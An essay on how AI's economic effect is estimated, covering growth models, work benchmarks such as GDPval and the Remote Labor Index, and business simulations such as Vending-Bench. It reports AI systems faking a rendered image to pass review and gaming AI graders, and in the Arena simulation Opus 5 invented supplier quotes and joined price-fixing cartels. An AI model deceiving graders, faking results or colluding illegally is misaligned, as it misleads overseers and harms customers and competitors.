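Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* uses a cotton mill to explain the problem. If the machine that packs the cotton is already running at its limit, packing is the bottleneck, so automating the weaving saves labour but does not let the mill sell any more cotton.

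Much the same happens across whole industries through the Baumol effect. As machines make some goods cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and GDP comes to consist mostly of essential things that are hard to automate. Inference Magazine gives the example of farming, which once made up about 90% of GDP and now makes up 0.8%. Even impressive improvements in farm machinery now add little to growth.

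Not all human work is a bottleneck, though. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes a model in which Pascual Restrepo distinguishes essential work from accessory work, which the economy can do without. In this model, labour's share of income approaches zero even if people keep some jobs. The last few occupations that delay FAOL in Grace's surveys might therefore not affect growth. Growth could take off while people still worked as priests and chess players, but not while every factory depended on work that only people could do.

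Economic growth can also fail to reflect benefits that people value. Agrawal and colleagues summarise work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz, who argue that GDP leaves out free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. The cheap AI doctors that Brockman and Sutskever imagined might therefore add little to GDP.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made one of the lowest well-known estimates of AI's economic effect. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI takes on by the average cost saving. He estimated that about 20% of work is exposed to AI and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of that within ten years, or about 4.6% of all work. With an average saving of 14.4%, total factor productivity would rise by about 0.66% over the decade (0.046 × 0.144), or less than 0.07% a year.

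Acemoglu's multiplication follows from Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics, and works well for small changes. If machines took over 5% of all work for free, it would give a gain of 5%, while the 1/(1 − *f*) formula gives 5.3%. The two methods differ greatly for large changes. At 90%, the multiplication would give a gain of 90%, while the formula gives 900%. His estimate is so low because he expects AI to take on little of the economy's work and to save a modest amount on it, not because of this difference in method. He excludes three quarters of the exposed work because automating it would not be profitable in time, so his figure is a poor guide to what AI could do if cost didn't matter.

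### Anthropic's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues use a similar multiplication, but separate capability from use. To a first approximation,

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × share of cases in which people use it × gain per use

In their middle scenario for 2030, AI can affect 30% of the economy's tasks, people use it in 40% of cases, and each use brings a gain of 57%, or 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. GDP rises more than this because firms invest in equipment and computing power.

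| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Cases in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The table helps explain how economists can disagree so much about growth. Compared with the modest scenario, AI in the extreme scenario affects 2.5 times as many tasks, people use it in three times as many cases, and the gain from each use is about 2.7 times as large on the logarithmic scale. None of these differences is outlandish, but together they make the TFP gain about 20 times as large. In the modest scenario, the result for GDP is 1.6%, only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate.

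The extreme scenario passes Nadella's 10% threshold, though only for the United States. If the growth lasts, it also passes the TFP threshold of Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal. None of the scenarios reaches Cotra's 20%, including one in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and nearly a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed. Most people would call such a world transformed, which suggests her threshold is too high to serve as a warning.

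The scenarios also show how much AI's effect on GDP depends on other things, such as the supply of capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital takes time to build up. If it were much scarcer than they assume, the same AI systems would make GDP in the extreme scenario only 21% higher than it would be without AI. If firms could get as much capital as they wanted without driving up its price, GDP would be 43% higher.

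Anthropic, which published the paper through its research institute, sells AI systems and benefits if people expect them to matter a great deal. Korinek and colleagues say the views are their own. They used Anthropic's Claude as a research assistant, and their starting figure for the tasks that AI affects comes partly from records of how people use Claude. Readers can check the equations themselves, but they have to take the choice of scenarios more on trust. The choice was cautious in one respect. An earlier estimate from conversations with Claude put the gain per use at 1.6 on the logarithmic scale, a fivefold increase in productivity. Korinek and colleagues started from about a quarter of that logarithmic figure, citing field trials and results at leading firms.

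They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and write that nobody can yet rule out any of them. Theory of this kind can show how much growth to expect if AI can do a given share of tasks and firms use it to a given extent, but not what that share or extent will be. The paper's survey of 10,980 US adults can't show this either, though its results illustrate how capability and use can differ. The median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals at six of eight listed tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. With the survey answers as inputs, the model gives a median GDP gain of 8.6%.

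### Research that speeds up research

The strongest case for growth of 20% or more depends on AI doing research. Better technology would make it possible to run more and better AI researchers, who would improve technology further. Whether this process accelerates or fades depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In Korinek and colleagues' model,

growth rate of ideas ∝ R / A²·⁸⁶

where R is the amount of research and A is the stock of ideas. A larger stock slows growth because the easy discoveries have gone. For growth to accelerate by itself, each 1% increase in the stock of ideas would have to bring more than 2.86% of extra research. In the model, AI does not change the share of GDP that goes to research, so 1% more output brings only 1% more research. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by just 0.6% by 2030.

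This effect is small largely because Korinek and colleagues' model leaves out feedback from research to the abilities of AI. They say their figure is probably a lower bound. If a discovery let a laboratory run ten times as many AI researchers on the same computers, research would grow far faster than GDP, and the condition for acceleration might hold. Other growth models that include such feedback can produce explosive growth.

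But research has its own bottlenecks. Agrawal and colleagues report that Ben Jones found limits on innovation even with unlimited machine intelligence, because people still have to run physical experiments, get regulatory approval and adopt the results. The 1/(1 − *f*) formula applies too. If AI did 80% of the work in a drug programme instantly and laboratory tests took the rest of the time, the programme would run five times as fast. Improving the AI at the same 80% would not help, but automating half of the testing would double the speed again. This is why Jones finds that AI's ability to do many research tasks matters more than exceptional performance on a few.

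Inference Magazine argues that computing power is the main constraint on research into AI itself. It quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that ten times the computing power would make the programme about five times as fast. AI systems that did research would have to share computing power with the experiments they proposed, so running these systems would be worthwhile only if their ideas were better than those of the human staff. The article predicts that AI will add between 3 and 9 percentage points to annual growth, probably toward the lower end. It predates the current generation of AI models, but better models would still compete with experiments for computing power.

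If machines could do every task, including building more machines, human labor would no longer limit growth. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* cites a 2024 model by Korinek and Suh in which a fully automated economy eventually grows by about 18% a year. But Inference Magazine reports that an Open Philanthropy study estimated only a one-in-three chance of growth above 30% a year, even once machines could do everything.

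Full automation might not be enough for rapid growth. Suppose every $1 of machines produces $1 of output a year, the owners reinvest a quarter of that output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines and output then both grow by 20% a year. Korinek and colleagues assume that the US economy has about $3.50 of capital for each $1 of annual output. If machines in the automated economy were no more productive than that, output would grow by only about 2% a year at the same rates of reinvestment and wear.

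## Controlled tests of AI on paid work

Economists can use growth theory to calculate a growth rate from the share of work that is automated, but they first need to know how large that share could be. The most direct way to find out is to give AI systems work that people do for pay and have qualified judges compare the results. Researchers have tested only parts of many jobs this way, so each study is a partial employment test. To interpret a score, you need to know which jobs the test samples, who judges the work and what they accept.

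### GDPval and office work

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 as a test of "economically valuable" tasks, echoing the wording of its Charter. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) offer it in *GDPval* as an alternative to adoption rates and GDP growth, which they call lagging indicators. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, they chose about five mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay. They counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60% of its O*NET tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This gave them 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

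Experts with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on things they had produced at work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price list and look up the relevant World Health Organization standards. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. The main results come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation.

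Other experts in the same occupation graded the work. They received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which they ranked, spending over an hour on each comparison. The AI wins if the grader prefers its work to the human expert's, and ties if the grader thinks the two are equally good. The headline score adds wins and ties. The grading was not perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so the score depends a good deal on who does the grading.

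At launch the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of the time. It did especially well on the appearance of documents and slides, while OpenAI's GPT-5 followed instructions better and calculated more accurately. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how much graders judged the work as a paying customer would and how much they judged it by its appearance. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74%.

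That 74% consists of 60% wins and 14% ties. Only the wins should count toward the Charter's "outperform humans". Nilsson's standard of acceptable work is lower than a win or a tie, because work can lose to an expert's and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review GPT-5's losing work. These experts most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the human version, and they rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. Suppose a model loses half its comparisons and 29% of those losses are unusable. It would score 50% on GDPval, but an employer could use about 85% of its work.

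It is less clear whether the employer would want to. About 3% of GPT-5's losses were catastrophic, which includes insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud. For a model that loses half the time, that would be about one task in 67. A firm might reject a bookkeeper who made such errors that often, however good the rest of their work was.

A score of 74% also doesn't mean that AI can do 74% of the occupations. A model could get that score by doing perfect work in about 33 of the 44 occupations and useless work in the rest, or by winning or tying on 74% of the tasks in every occupation without mastering any of them. Actual results fall between these extremes. In the launch results, the best models came close to parity with experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, but all of them did poorly in some other sectors.

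OpenAI wrote the definition, designed the test and sells some of the models tested. A competitor's model came first at launch, which is mildly reassuring. Outsiders can now see less of the testing, which is a larger problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI has an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor, but that gain alone doesn't establish either model's score. It could be a rise from 20% to about 26% or from 90% to about 96%.

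### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, built a test called the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) from work that clients had already bought. They paid freelancers on the platform Upwork an average of $41 per past project for the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. They added some projects from elsewhere, for a total of 240. The projects had taken the freelancers 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours. The median project price was $200.

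The sample covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that required talking with the client or a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Evaluators also had to be able to see or hear the result in a web viewer. The sample therefore leans toward design, video, architecture, audio and 3D models, and has much less of the office writing that dominates GDPval.

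Three evaluators compare each AI submission with the freelancer's version. The submission passes if a majority think it fulfils the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of careful judgement when nearly every submission fails. Two people who each passed 3% of the projects at random would agree about as often (0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94).

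In October 2025 the best system, an AI agent called Manus, successfully completed six of the projects, or 2.5%. GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720 out of about $144,000, so its score by market value was 1.2%. Evaluators found missing or incomplete components in 36% of submissions and corrupted files in 18%, and some agents delivered eight-second videos when the client had wanted eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and simple data visualisation.

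The scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 15.8%, about twice that of the next model. That result dates from July 2026, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. On the leaderboard of 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, or 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with about half that score, 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra was third with 20.8%.

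Some of this improvement comes from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first models had an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By the time Fable 5 was tested, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI system to criticise their drafts. But Claude Opus 4.5 had scored only about 4% even after the testers extended the time limit and installed more software, so most of the later gain probably came from better models or the added critic.

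The Center for AI Safety says the top score is doubling every three months. This cannot last long, since two more doublings would take it past 100%.

### Why one test gave 74% and the other 4%

In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Depending on which score they read, someone might have concluded that AI was about to meet OpenAI's definition of AGI or that it could do hardly any paid work.

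| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work sampled | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Drawings, 3D models, video, audio and web apps |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Comparison | Blind ranking by experts in the occupation | Judged against the freelancer's version |
| What counts as success | As good as the expert's work or better | As good or better, and acceptable to a client |
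| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The difference in length alone seems to explain little of the gap. Models did win less often on GDPval's longer tasks, but when the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken people, the success rate did not fall as the projects got longer. Current models can finish digital art or coding work in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

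The type of output probably explains much more. Models are better with text than with images, sound and three-dimensional objects, and they still have trouble operating professional graphics software. This also makes it hard for them to detect their own mistakes. Checking a 3D model of a house, for example, requires opening it, turning it around and comparing it with the floor plan, whereas a memo only has to be reread. In 15% of the first submissions, evaluators found inconsistencies between files, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next.

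Different standards of acceptance widened the gap further. A GDPval task usually requires one or two files, and an AI system wins if its version is better than one expert's, even if neither is very good. A freelance project may include a 3D model and five animations, and a client who commissioned all of them wouldn't pay for a set with one missing.

Missing context explains less, because both tests supply all the necessary information at the start, which makes them easier than a real job. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse. Freelancers often work from a self-contained brief, but an employee is expected to know things like which client complained last month and why the firm no longer uses a certain supplier.

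The gap between the best scores on GDPval and on the freelance projects has narrowed since February, when it was 70 points. It would now be 33 points if the top GDPval score were still 74%, and 59 points even if some model had a perfect score. Most of the narrowing has come from higher scores on the freelance projects, which had far more room for improvement.

### Capability in hours of human work

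METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure called the time horizon, which doesn't depend on job titles. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a four-hour horizon may need only a few minutes to do a four-hour task.

To estimate it, METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve for how its success rate falls as the human time rises. A simple version of such a curve is

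chance of success = 1 / (1 + *t* / *h*)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the horizon. METR also estimates how steeply the curve falls, which this version fixes in advance. With a horizon of four hours, the model has a 50% chance at a four-hour task, 33% at an eight-hour task and 80% at a one-hour task. An employer who needed 99% reliability could give it only tasks that take a person less than two and a half minutes. The same model can therefore seem close to doing half a day's work or barely able to do a routine chore, depending on how many failures the employer will tolerate.

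METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models precisely. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set, and it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Testers need enough tasks both shorter and longer than a model's horizon to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If a set contains only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one lucky success changes the success rate for long tasks by 20 percentage points, and the estimated horizon could jump from 20 hours to 40. If a model passes nearly everything, the curve of its success rate reaches 50% beyond the longest task, where the curve's shape is a guess. A reported horizon of 30 hours in 2026 would thus be good evidence that a model can do very long software tasks, but poor evidence that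 it is better than one with a horizon of 20 hours.

METR's measure also doesn't apply to all paid work. It relies on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. That assumption is reasonable for coding, but it fits the results from the Center for AI Safety's freelance projects so badly that the Center decided not to calculate time horizons for them.

### A trial with experienced developers

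GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare AI with people. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which METR tested what happens when skilled people use AI. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in large open-source projects they already knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. If the developers had chosen, they might have saved AI for the tasks where it was most useful, and METR couldn't have separated the effect of AI from the difficulty of the task.

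Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. This is a strong reason to doubt surveys in which workers estimate how much time AI saves them.

The slowdown finding applies less widely, because the trial had only 16 developers, they knew their own code far better than most programmers know theirs, and the AI models dated from the first half of 2025. The trial doesn't show that AI slowed down beginners, or that it slows down experts today.

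METR's follow-up in February 2026 was inconclusive. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, METR warned of selection effects and called the new results "very weak evidence". Selection is hard to avoid once a tool becomes popular. If the developers who benefit most refuse to work without AI, or withhold tasks they would hate to do by hand, a trial misses the cases in which AI helps most. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. That estimate measures the pace of a company's research, not the time one developer spends on one task.

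### Twenty steps in a row

A worker has to do many things correctly in a row, which is much harder than doing each one correctly most of the time. Suppose a bookkeeper's monthly accounts require 20 steps, and an AI system does each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing without an error is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. To finish without an error half the time, it would have to get each step right 96.6% of the time.

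Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* contains 122 long professional tasks and reports both a score and a pass rate. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the tasks.

Checking changes the result a lot. Suppose a checker looks at every step, catches a fraction *c* of the errors and never rejects correct work. The system retries each rejected step once, again with a 90% chance of success. The chance that a step ends up right is then 0.9 + 0.1 × *c* × 0.9.

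| Checking | Each step right | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 12% |
| Catches half the errors, one retry | 94.5% | 32% |
| Catches 80% of the errors, one retry | 97.2% | 57% |
| Catches every error, one retry | 99% | 82% |
| Catches every error, two retries | 99.9% | 98% |

A good supervisor also checks the work early, because less of it then has to be redone. If a perfect checker examines each step and sends it back until it is right, the system needs about 22 attempts in total to complete all 20 steps. If the checker sees only the finished accounts and can say only that something is wrong, the system has to do the whole job about eight times on average, which is about 164 steps.

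Rapid progress on whole projects may reflect fairly modest progress on the steps. If every project in the Remote Labor Index required 20 independent steps to succeed, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% would mean that the success rate per step rose from about 83% to 96%. Real projects are messier, but this calculation helps explain why the score stayed near zero for a while and then rose so fast.

The system can do better or worse than the assumption of independence implies. If it makes all its mistakes on a few jobs, it may complete nearly 90% of jobs without any error. But retrying doesn't help when the system makes the same mistake every time. Suppose half of the errors in the example come from steps that the system cannot do. Even with perfect checking and unlimited retries, each step has at most a 95% chance of success, and the whole job at most 36%.

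Somebody also has to do the checking. In GDPval, experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. If the expert tries the AI once and redoes the task whenever the result isn't good enough,

expected time = AI's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

GPT-5 took less than five minutes per task, about 90 times faster than a person. For GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the formula gives 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been faster working alone. METR's developers may have slowed down partly because they also had to read and often correct what the AI wrote. Even if GPT-5 won every time, reviewing its work would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times.

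Using a second AI system as the checker would be cheaper. The Center for AI Safety found that an AI critic improved the work on freelance projects, because the systems that did the work accepted it too readily. But an AI judge it tried in place of the human evaluators passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D file would have found the crude model behind it. AI judges may also reward work that clients would not. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

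### From finished work to whole jobs

These tests provide solid evidence that AI can produce a wide range of professional work from a complete brief. The improvement also seems to extend beyond a few specialities. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on how well AI performed over 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET. They found little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks, and describe most progress as continuous and broad. This is evidence against the picture of a large collection of narrow programs that take over one job at a time, at least for text-based work.

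Saying that AI can do the jobs is a much bigger step. Brand and Burnham expect that even perfect scores on tests like GDPval would change how people work without replacing them, since workers would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation where Brand and Burnham published their comparison, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch's staff know what they need from a colleague, although one small organisation isn't representative of the economy.

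A colleague also takes responsibility for the work. A bookkeeper who sends out the wrong figures has to notice the error, tell the client and correct it, and may lose the job. In a controlled test, the AI's work ends when it hands over its files. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation of savings leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which in some fields could exceed the total savings on routine work.

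GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also leave out learning on the job. They present each task once, and nobody tests whether a system does its tenth assignment for a client better than its first. To test whether a system is educable in Nilsson's sense, researchers would have to employ it for months and measure how much less help it needed over time. The developers in METR's study had years of such learning, which may be another reason AI helped them so little in 2025.

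Both tests also exclude, by design, tasks that require talking to clients or colleagues, so they don't measure coordination. A system might write a flawless project plan but be unable to get three departments to follow it. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the newsletter One Useful Thing considers calling Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI for intellectual work on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

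Physical work requires separate tests with robots. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can perform three quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, though mostly in limited settings, and that robots and language models together could affect about 80% of working time. Driving and warehouse work are highly exposed to robots, but robots can do little of a nurse's or a general repairer's work, even in a carefully controlled environment. A warehouse robot that works only on a level floor with labelled shelves might pass Nilsson's test for some warehouse jobs but not others. It would rarely meet Grace's cost condition, because Anthropic finds that robots can compete on cost for just 0.3% of job tasks.

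## Suleyman's money-making test and trials of AI-run businesses

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed in 2023 that researchers give an AI system some money and see whether it can make more. A shopkeeper has to live with earlier decisions in a way that an AI system in a controlled test does not, because money spent on stock that nobody wants cannot be spent on anything else.

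### The modern Turing test

Suleyman described his "modern Turing test" in his book *The Coming Wave* and in a July 2023 column for MIT Technology Review. ACS's *A new Turing Test should see if AI can make money* quotes the column's instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months with an investment of $100,000. In the book, the platform is Amazon, according to *Notes about The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman*.

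The AI would have to research the market, design a product, find a manufacturer on a site like Alibaba, negotiate contracts and arrange shipping. It would then write a listing, sell the product on Amazon or Walmart.com and run the marketing. These steps come partly from the column and partly from a Bloomberg article quoted in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023). Chatbots could already outline a strategy and draft some copy in 2023, so Suleyman wanted to see whether an AI could connect all the steps itself.

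Suleyman would allow some human help. He asks for "minimal oversight" in the column, and a review of the book, also titled *The Coming Wave*, mentions caveats about bank accounts and "a few minor human interventions". Signing a bank form for the AI doesn't affect what the test measures, but approving its decisions might. If a person turns down nine product ideas and accepts the tenth, that person has helped to choose the product. A tester should therefore record which of the AI's ideas people reject, as well as the forms they sign for it.

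"Make $1 million" could also refer to sales. A shop that buys stock for $770,000 and sells it for $1 million earns only $230,000 before other costs. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* describes the aim as turning $100,000 into $1 million, which is harder and probably what Suleyman meant.

### Artificial capable intelligence

Suleyman told Bloomberg that the original Turing test reveals nothing about what a system can do or understand, or whether it can plan far ahead. His own test is for artificial capable intelligence (ACI), meaning AI that can set goals and achieve complex ones with little human help. He thought the technology industry paid too much attention to AGI, which he considered distant, and too little to what AI could do within a few years. In the column he wrote that he wanted to know whether the machine could make a meaningful impact in the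 world, not whether it was intelligent "as such". He argued that an AI with access to a computer could do a vast range of business tasks, since most of global GDP passes through screens in some way.

He restated the test in a January 2026 post on X, quoted in Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman*. He now called ACI the next big milestone "on our way to AGI" and asked whether an agent could take $100,000 and "legally turn it into $1M". An agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as sending emails or placing orders. The word "legally" rules out making the money through crime, but the post omits the original test's web platform and deadline. Without a deadline, an agent could pass by buying an index fund that returns 7% a year and holding it for about 34 years.

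Suleyman has been too optimistic about when AI would pass his test. In June 2023 he expected it to happen within two years. He later told the newsletter Metatrends that he expected AI to have the necessary abilities by 2027.

### What a tenfold return would show

The best defence of the test came from Kenny Easwaran, a commenter on Language Log. He wrote that it shows whether a system will make a big difference in the world by itself, because anything that can *reliably* turn $100,000 into $1 million will soon have a lot of wealth and power. He did not claim that it measures human-level intelligence. Six tenfold returns in a row would turn $100,000 into $100 billion, which is OpenAI's reported profit threshold. No market for kitchen gadgets is that large, so even a very capable agent would have to keep finding bigger opportunities.

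Failing the test shows little, because most competent people would fail it too. Suppose a seller earns 30% on each batch of stock, after all costs, and spends everything on the next batch. Multiplying the money by ten takes nine batches (1.3⁹ ≈ 10.6). If each batch takes two months to make, ship and sell, the nine batches take 18 months. To finish in six months, with three batches, the seller would have to earn about 115% on each. Language Log also objects that many intelligent people would be bad at this task or refuse to do it, and that people in other fields could just as well define ACI by the ability to manage a lawsuit or a home renovation.

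A single pass of the test might be due to luck. If a strategy has a 1% chance of a tenfold return by luck alone, and 100 agents try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The public would probably hear about the success and not the failures.

Luck is a bigger problem if the agent may gamble. A fair bet that turns $100,000 into $1 million wins one time in ten, so an agent with no skill could have a 10% chance of passing. Suleyman's 2023 version mostly prevents this by requiring the agent to sell things, but his 2026 version doesn't, since gambling is legal in many places.

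Repeated trials would help distinguish skill from luck. Suppose researchers ran the test 20 times, with a new $100,000 each time, and the agent passed three times. If luck gave it a 1% chance of passing each trial, three or more passes would happen in only about one such experiment in 1,000. If it had been placing fair bets with a 10% chance of passing each trial, they would happen about a third of the time. The researchers would therefore still need to see how the agent made the money. They would also have to put $2 million at risk.

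They would also need a human comparison group, such as 20 experienced online sellers with the same stake and deadline. An AI that doubled its money did badly if most of the sellers tripled theirs, while one that broke even did well if nearly all of them lost money, even though it failed Suleyman's test. Comparing final balances would be more informative than counting passes. Three passes by the AI and none by the sellers would still be weak evidence that the AI was better, because if the two groups were equally good, all three passes would go to the AI about 12% of the time.

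The result also depends on how many others have the same idea. If a new gadget can earn its sellers $900,000 in total, a single agent that finds it turns $100,000 into $1 million. If ten copies of the agent find it, each ends up with $190,000 at most, and less if they undercut each other, even though the model is just as capable. This problem is worse for AI than for people because a developer can sell the same model to thousands of customers.

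Nobody seems to have run Suleyman's test formally. In March 2023 a writer named Jackson Fall gave GPT-4 a budget of $100 and followed its business advice, but he did the work himself. Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously* claims that an agent called Truth Terminal has since shown that an AI can pass. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin, it promoted a cryptocurrency called GOAT on X, and its wallet rose above $1 million in value. That is a larger multiple than Suleyman asked for, but Truth Terminal did not make or sell a product. It is also a single case that people noticed after it succeeded, and there is no count of similar agents that failed.

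### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI in business settings, built a much cheaper, repeatable test. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each language model $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The model researches products, emails wholesalers and sets prices. A second AI stands in for the person who fills the machine. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula determines how much customers buy. For example, if the formula assumes that sales fall 1.5% for each 1% rise in price, charging 20% more than the reference price cuts sales by 30%. The formula also adjusts for the weather, the day of the week and the choice of products.

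Each model had five runs, and one person who was new to the task had a single run of five hours.

| | Average final worth | Worst final worth | Fewest units sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

Sonnet had the best average but sold nothing in one run. In its shortest run, it tried to stock products that had not arrived, announced that it was closing the business and then tried to contact the FBI because the $2 fee kept coming out of its account. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and the point at which the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory might not prevent them.

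The averages also overstate the models' performance. Final worth includes unsold stock at its wholesale price, and only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than the original $500 in cash. The human run covered only 67 simulated days, while o3-mini lasted for as many as 222 and so had more time to earn money.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and scores the agent only on its cash. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average, according to Futurism. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, though no person has done so.

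Opus 4.6 multiplied its $500 by 16, more than the tenfold return Suleyman set as a target. But a vending machine can only sell so much. If the model had started with $100,000 and made the same $7,500 profit, its return would have been 7.5%. Whether a model reaches a target multiple therefore depends heavily on the size of its stake, so it is more useful to compare its profit with what a good human could earn from the same business.

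### Profit and the law

In Arena, a version of the simulation, several agents compete with one machine each. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 played it in the summer of 2026, and Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). It invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it also joined schemes to coordinate prices and broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. It noted that price-fixing might violate US antitrust law but later moved toward similar schemes.

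The word "legally" in Suleyman's test therefore matters. A tester who looked only at the bank balance would reward agents for price-fixing. To enforce the legal requirement, the tester would also have to read the agents' messages.

An agent that behaves better may earn less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than earlier models and did not use their deceptive tactics, but also made less money. Honesty may not fully explain the lower earnings, since Opus 4.8 also did worse on a separate benchmark, Blueprint-Bench 2.

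### Project Vend

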